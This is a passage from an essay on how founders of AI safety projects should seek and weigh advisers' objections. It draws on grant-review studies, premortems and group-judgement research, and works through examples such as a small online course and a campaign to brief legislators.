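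Scores can't show that the novel proposals deserved better, since unusual research may be worse on average. The result still matters for a small circle of advisers, because they may share a mistaken dislike of unfamiliar plans, which the aide can't correct by consulting more of them. A plan can also be unfamiliar to them without being novel. Lobbying, for example, is among the oldest ways to influence a government, but it may look strange to someone who has spent ten years on machine learning.

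The other experiment tested what happens when reviewers learn one another's opinions. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues recruited 369 reviewers from seven universities, who made 761 evaluations of 97 proposals in two grant competitions. After each reviewer gave a score, the researchers showed them other scores, varied whether these were higher or lower than the reviewer's own, and let the reviewer revise. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also focused more on finding weaknesses.

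Suppose one adviser rates the aide's briefings at eight out of ten and another at four, for an average of six. After they compare notes, the enthusiast comes down by two points and the sceptic goes up by one, so the average falls to 5.5 although neither has learned anything new about Congress. The numbers are invented, but Lane and colleagues found a shift in the same direction. In a field where advisers often hear each other's opinion of a project before giving their own, its ratings can fall this way several times before a funder asks anyone.

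Such caution may be worthwhile when a project could do lasting damage, because a sceptic is then more likely to have noticed something important. When the worst outcome is some wasted money, the same caution mainly stops good ideas. The medical reviewers gave more weight to negative information even though the main risk of the research they were judging was usually that it would fail.

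## How should a founder consult, and when is it right to go ahead against advice?

Kat Woods, who now posts as Kat Spartz, was the forum organiser who dropped a project in 2020 over experts' worries that hadn't convinced her. She deferred to their greater experience. *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (Spartz, 2021) announced an organisation that would look for promising AI safety projects and get them started. When a reader asked how it would avoid doing harm, Spartz replied on 20 March 2021, giving her decision to drop the earlier project as an example of her caution.

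### Was she right to stop?

Experienced people often know more than they manage to put into an email, and a newcomer may find a sound objection weak because she hasn't seen what makes it persuasive. Spartz had previously founded charities working on poverty and animal welfare. She thought people could easily do accidental harm even in those relatively forgiving fields, and that AI safety was smaller and had more at stake. The reader who had asked about harm approved of her decision and mentioned the unilateralist's curse as another reason for it. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) shows mathematically that even someone much more accurate than a group should give the group's opinion some weight, because it contains some information about the truth.

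But giving objections some weight is far from giving them a veto. Many of the experts liked the project, and those who didn't had different reasons. If three people each feared a different hazard, the other experts may have thought of each hazard and dismissed it. Separate hazards do add up, though, and three independent risks of 5% make a 14% chance that at least one of them happens. Spartz had also heard the reasons for the objections. An experienced person's verdict deserves trust partly because there is probably a good explanation behind it, so it should count for less once the explanation turns out to be weak.

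She didn't say what the project was, who the experts were, how many of them objected or what they feared. If they feared lasting damage to other people's work, stopping was reasonable even though they hadn't convinced her, but if they only doubted that the project would achieve much, she gave up too easily. Because she kept the details private, no other founder can fix the plan or learn to avoid it. A founder who consults in a more structured way can at least find out which of these worries the experts have.

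### Sort the plan before asking anyone

Before writing to advisers, a founder should work out whether she could undo the damage if the plan went badly, and how much of it would fall on other people.

| | Damage falls mostly on the founder | Damage spreads to other people's work |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Start, and ask for advice along the way | Tell the people affected, then try a small version |
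| Hard to undo | Ask a few people who have taken the same risk | Consult widely before starting |

Consulting can reveal damage before it happens, while trying the plan can reveal it only afterwards. When mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, this advantage is small and a founder usually learns more by starting. *How to fail until you succeed*, a founders' guide from March 2026, recommends showing users a rough version quickly, testing the riskiest assumptions and dropping bad ideas fast. This is good advice for projects in the top left of the table but bad advice for those in the bottom right. The series it belongs to warns that a habit of quick action can be dangerous because of the unilateralist's curse, and says its final post will discuss this. In early December 2026, the author page of Brinkman, the series' main author, did not yet list that post.

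People find it hard to think of ways their own plan could go wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein's remedy is the premortem. The team leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person separately writes down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. Klein argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that too many people keep their doubts to themselves during planning. In a premortem, they criticise the plan in answer to a question, which is socially easier than raising an objection.

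The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. *The premortem*, a review of the method, corrects a popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. The figure comes from a 1989 experiment that counted the reasons people gave but didn't check whether they were right. In a later study, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak, and doing a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons. Lowering confidence is useful when a founder is overconfident, but it doesn't improve the plan itself.

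A study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers is more relevant. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and a panel scored their answers without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting the surprising problems that planners had missed in the real case.

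*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), a master's thesis, found that teams of army cadets broke fewer rules in field exercises when they used a premortem, and took no longer to plan. Asking people to imagine the worst case did about as well in one of Peabody's experiments and worse in another, so the exact wording may not matter much. A premortem also doesn't need a team. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no significant difference in confidence between students who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, although it tested only 43 people.

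A founder who runs out of ideas can find prompts in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026). Schmied wrote the list after failing to find a good one for the whole field. One risk it includes is that bad regulation makes things worse.

### Choose people who learn from different sources

If eight advisers all learned about a committee from the same person, consulting all eight adds little to consulting one. A founder can check for this by asking each adviser how they know. If two name the same person, the founder should count their warnings as one and, if possible, talk to that person.

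Advisers from outside the community are useful partly because they read and hear different things. Transformer reports that AI safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon have little patience for writing papers, and that the community has built its own channels for sharing what it knows. Someone who spent ten years on a legislator's staff has probably never used those channels, so she is unlikely to have picked up the researchers' mistakes about legislators, though she may be wrong about AI.

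The aide should also consult someone who would suffer if she got it wrong, such as a group that already briefs the same offices, and someone who has tried something similar. She could ask incubators too. The list *ai safety and entrepreneurship* includes Catalyze Impact and the Constellation Incubator, which both accept people who don't yet have an idea, so their staff presumably see many early plans. A founder who had spent about nine months setting up a research organisation recalled making the most progress with people who had already thought about the same specific subject, which might have taken many weeks to work out alone.

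### Written answers first, discussion second

The same founder used to send people a document with guidelines for feedback at the top and ask for five minutes of comments by the following Friday. This request is easy to grant, and it gets each person's opinion in writing before they have heard anyone else's.

Suppose the true chance that the aide's briefings will backfire is 20%, and five advisers separately put it at 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Their average is right. If they meet first and the most worried adviser dominates the conversation, they might all settle on 30%. Their average would then be ten points too high, even though their typical individual error (the square root of the average squared error) would have fallen from about 14 points to 10.

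Pilgrim and Becker found that a general rule explains this odd result. When people talk, the change in their average individual squared error equals the change in the squared error of the group's average opinion plus the change in the spread of opinions. Talking made opinions more alike in 90% of 2,236 group trials from six earlier papers, so individuals usually improve even when the group's average gets worse. The group's average tends to get worse when a few people have too much influence or when everyone drifts towards the average opinion.

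The aide can collect all five advisers' opinions, so she should do it before they talk to each other. A funder who will ask only one of them may get a better answer after they have talked.

Discussion is still worth having once she has the written answers. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) notes that people who start further from the truth usually revise their estimates more, which moves the group closer to the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment in which small groups that talked for one minute were collectively more accurate than people who had judged alone. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the earlier research as conflicting, with some studies finding clear benefits and others finding herding. Nearly all of this research also concerns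 questions with a known numerical answer, unlike the question of whether a new organisation will do harm.

Once the first answers are written down, the aide can see whether an adviser later changed their mind because of a new fact or only because someone else was pessimistic. Evidence for the second danger comes from Lane and colleagues, who found that grant reviewers moved further towards a lower score than towards a higher one.

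### Ask how the harm would happen

"What do you think of my plan?" invites a verdict. A page with five questions gets more useful answers:

1. If this project damaged other people's work, what would be the most likely way, step by step?
2. How likely is that, as a percentage, and how long would the damage last?
3. Have you seen this happen, heard about it, or worked it out yourself?
4. If you expect no damage, do you think the project would achieve anything?
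5. What change would remove most of your worry?

An adviser who is "a bit nervous" may mean a 2% chance of disaster or a 40% chance of an awkward meeting, and a percentage shows which. The number will be rough, but the aide can compare it with other people's. A step-by-step account of what could go wrong gives her something to check or prevent. If an adviser can't describe any steps, she should ask once more before giving the worry much weight, since it may come from experience that is hard to put into words.

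Question 4 distinguishes "useless" from "harmful", and doubts about usefulness can be hard to act on. In the discussion under *How to fail until you succeed*, one participant thought that outsiders could probably tell when a founder was carrying out an idea badly, but that advice on whether to keep improving an idea or switch to another was very hard to give or get. Holden Karnofsky's usual career advice, quoted in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, is to gather several options that could each be the best and then choose by personal fit and energy. That seems a fair way to choose between harmless projects when advisers disagree about their value.

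Some objections are too broad to help with this decision. The same post reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025, for reasons similar to Karnofsky's doubt about whether his own work does more good than harm. If an adviser has that doubt about the whole field, it may be a reason for the aide to work in another field, but it doesn't show that briefing legislators is worse than the adviser's own job.

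Asking only about failure may make everyone gloomier than the plan deserves, so the founder should also ask what would help it succeed. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) tested a discussion of both. Teams of three described the result they wanted, what could help, what could get in the way and what they would do about it. In an experiment with 119 teams solving puzzles, those that held this discussion first showed signs of better performance and communication. The other teams had no structured discussion, so the experiment can't show whether this works better than a premortem.

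### Change the plan, test it and set a date

The founder should look through the answers for suggested changes before she counts who is for or against the project. If an adviser says a different slide or first audience would resolve their worry, she can often remove the objection in an afternoon. She should then send the new version to the people who objected, so that they don't keep repeating their opinion of the old one.

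The next step is a trial small enough to fail safely. Before it starts, the founder should write down what would make her stop, or she will be tempted to treat any result as encouraging. A trial works only if any damage is contained, and even one meeting with a powerful and talkative official may not meet that condition.

A founder should tell advisers in her first email what day she will decide. They then know how long they have to reply, and she can't keep asking new people until one tells her what she wants to hear. After that day, she should reopen the question only if someone reports serious and lasting harm.

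### A small online course

Suppose a founder wants to run a six-week online reading course on AI risk for twelve volunteers. The worst likely outcome is that a few people learn something wrong or get bored, and she can correct the material the same evening. Few people outside the course would notice if she cancelled it. The course belongs in the top left of the table.

She needs perhaps two conversations, one with someone who has run such a course and one with someone who can check the material for errors. She can have both in a week while she recruits participants. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a past participant in the camp, a low-cost programme where newcomers work on research projects, had a hard time seeing how it could do net harm, writing that at worst people would discover that they disliked one kind of research. That reasoning holds for most small courses, though someone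 who enjoyed a programme is not a neutral judge of it.

Experts may also misjudge what will work for beginners. Lens Academy, the online school that Brinkman runs, built an introductory course around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Brinkman's impression was that newcomers to AI safety appreciated the book more than insiders did. If that's right, a founder who asked ten insiders whether to use it could easily have dropped a book her students would have liked. She can learn more from the first week of trying it with twelve students.

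The founder would need more advice if the course grew or taught riskier material. Lens Academy wants to teach at a large scale, and a course that gives thousands of people their first impression of the field can affect everyone else who works in it. A course of any size that taught working techniques for bypassing AI safeguards would belong in the bottom right.

### A campaign to brief legislators

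The aide's plan is in the bottom right from the start. If her first meeting with an office leaves a bad impression, she can't undo it by cancelling later meetings, and it would hurt other groups too.

She might ask eight people: two former committee staffers from different parties, someone from a group that already briefs these offices, someone whose own campaign failed, two AI researchers to check her claims, and two people who have briefed legislators on another technical subject, such as nuclear safety. She gives them a week to answer in writing and plans to decide at the end of the following week. Their replies might look like this.

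| Reply | What kind of worry it is | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff forget most briefings within a day." | Useless | Leaves a one-page summary behind; doesn't count it as a reason to stop |
| "The clerk remembers a bad briefing and will refuse you. 30%." | Harm to this project, easy to check | Calls the clerk, and asks a staff member to invite her |
| "The slide on extinction will sound absurd. 40%." | Harm she can prevent | Tries two versions on former staff |
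| "One party will decide that this is the other party's issue. 5%, and it would last for years." | Lasting harm to everyone | Starts with one office from each party and avoids endorsing a bill |

The last worry has the lowest percentage but deserves the most attention. Suppose a lasting setback would do other groups twenty times as much harm as a successful campaign would do good. The campaign is then worth starting only if the chance of such a setback is below about 4.8%, or one in 21. At 5%, she should not go ahead. If starting with both parties lowers the chance to 2%, the campaign is comfortably worth starting. These numbers are invented, and an adviser could fairly argue that the harm is five times or a hundred times the benefit, but the disagreement would then be about a stated harm and a particular change to the plan.

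Her trial could be two meetings with offices where she already knows someone. After each meeting, she asks a friendly staff member what people said once she had left, and whether the office would meet another group on the same subject. If either office says no, she stops and goes back to her advisers. She would need another round of advice before starting a public campaign for a bill, because she can't test that on a small scale first.

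### When going ahead is defensible

Suppose two of the eight still want her to stop. She can reasonably go ahead if the failure they describe would mostly mean losing her own time and money, or doing damage she could repair. If they fear something worse, she can still go ahead if she has removed the cause or can show that the objection depends on a mistake. To check this, she should write out the objection in her own words and send it to the person who made it. If they reply that she has missed the point, she doesn't yet understand the objection she is overruling.

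A founder may give an objection less weight if the adviser heard it second-hand, would lose out to a new competitor, or has different goals. But the objection may still be correct. For example, a group that already briefs a committee may not want a competitor, but it may also be the only one that knows how the chair reacts to strangers.

Going ahead is much harder to defend when several people with independent first-hand knowledge describe the same lasting harm to others, and the founder has no counterargument except confidence in her plan. The people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk. She also cannot rely on favourable replies if she described a milder plan than the one she intends to carry out, or kept asking until she had enough of them.

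One objection is sometimes enough reason for a founder to wait. If a researcher tells her that a guide would expose something dangerous and that explaining the danger would spread it, she should wait until another trusted person who can safely know the details has checked. She shouldn't make the same exception for "I can't say why, but people have concerns", because someone could say that about any project.

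A founder who decides to go ahead against advice should tell the people who objected what she changed, when she will start and what would make her stop. This lets other groups prepare and gives the objectors an unusual chance to find out whether their warning was right.

### What advisers and funders owe the founder

A founder who asks for criticism shows people the weakest parts of her plan, so an adviser should first tell her whether they also advise funders, make grants or run a competing project. Public lists of advisers make these conflicts easier to check. Nonlinear's announcement named its first five advisers, among them Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of Macroscopic. A founder who emails a senior researcher privately usually has no such list.

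An adviser can share concerns when a funder calls, but they should say what the worry was, which version they saw and when, and whether they read it or only heard about it. A vague answer like "I had some concerns" leaves the funder to imagine something worse. It is more honest and fairer to the aide to say, "I read a draft in March and thought one slide would annoy people; I don't know whether she changed it."

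Before making a final decision, funders should share their reasons with the applicant, as far as confidentiality allows, and let the applicant respond. They can't do this for every short application, but they can for finalists and for anyone they plan to reject over downside risk. The applicant may need only a few minutes to correct a factual mistake about the project.

The main objection to naming advisers to the applicant is that they would speak less frankly. They may have to work with her for years, or one day need a grant from her friends. Klein observed that people hold back doubts even within their own team, and they have more reason to when criticising a stranger who could find out. If every funder named its advisers, people might first stop giving the most important warnings, such as an employee's account of mistreatment.

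Funders have several ways to protect an adviser without leaving the applicant in the dark:

- An adviser can write two paragraphs, one for the applicant and one for the funder only.
- A funder can publish the names of everyone it consults in a year without saying who judged which project.
- An applicant can name rivals in advance and ask the funder to treat their opinions with caution.
- The funder can put the concern to her as a question, such as "How would you respond if an office refused to meet other groups?"

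These methods work less well in a small field, where a detailed objection can reveal its source. If only one other person was in the room when a briefing went wrong, the aide will know who described it. The funder can at least tell her that private information affected the decision, and ask a second person with no stake to check that information.

A funder can sometimes turn a worry raised in private into a grant condition. An adviser to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for work that supports the effective altruism movement, once recommended making a grant conditional on a written contract, because the people involved might misunderstand who controlled the money and owned the project. The fund agreed, and later said it would very probably not have asked for a contract without that advice. Applicants can accept or dispute such a condition without knowing who suggested it.
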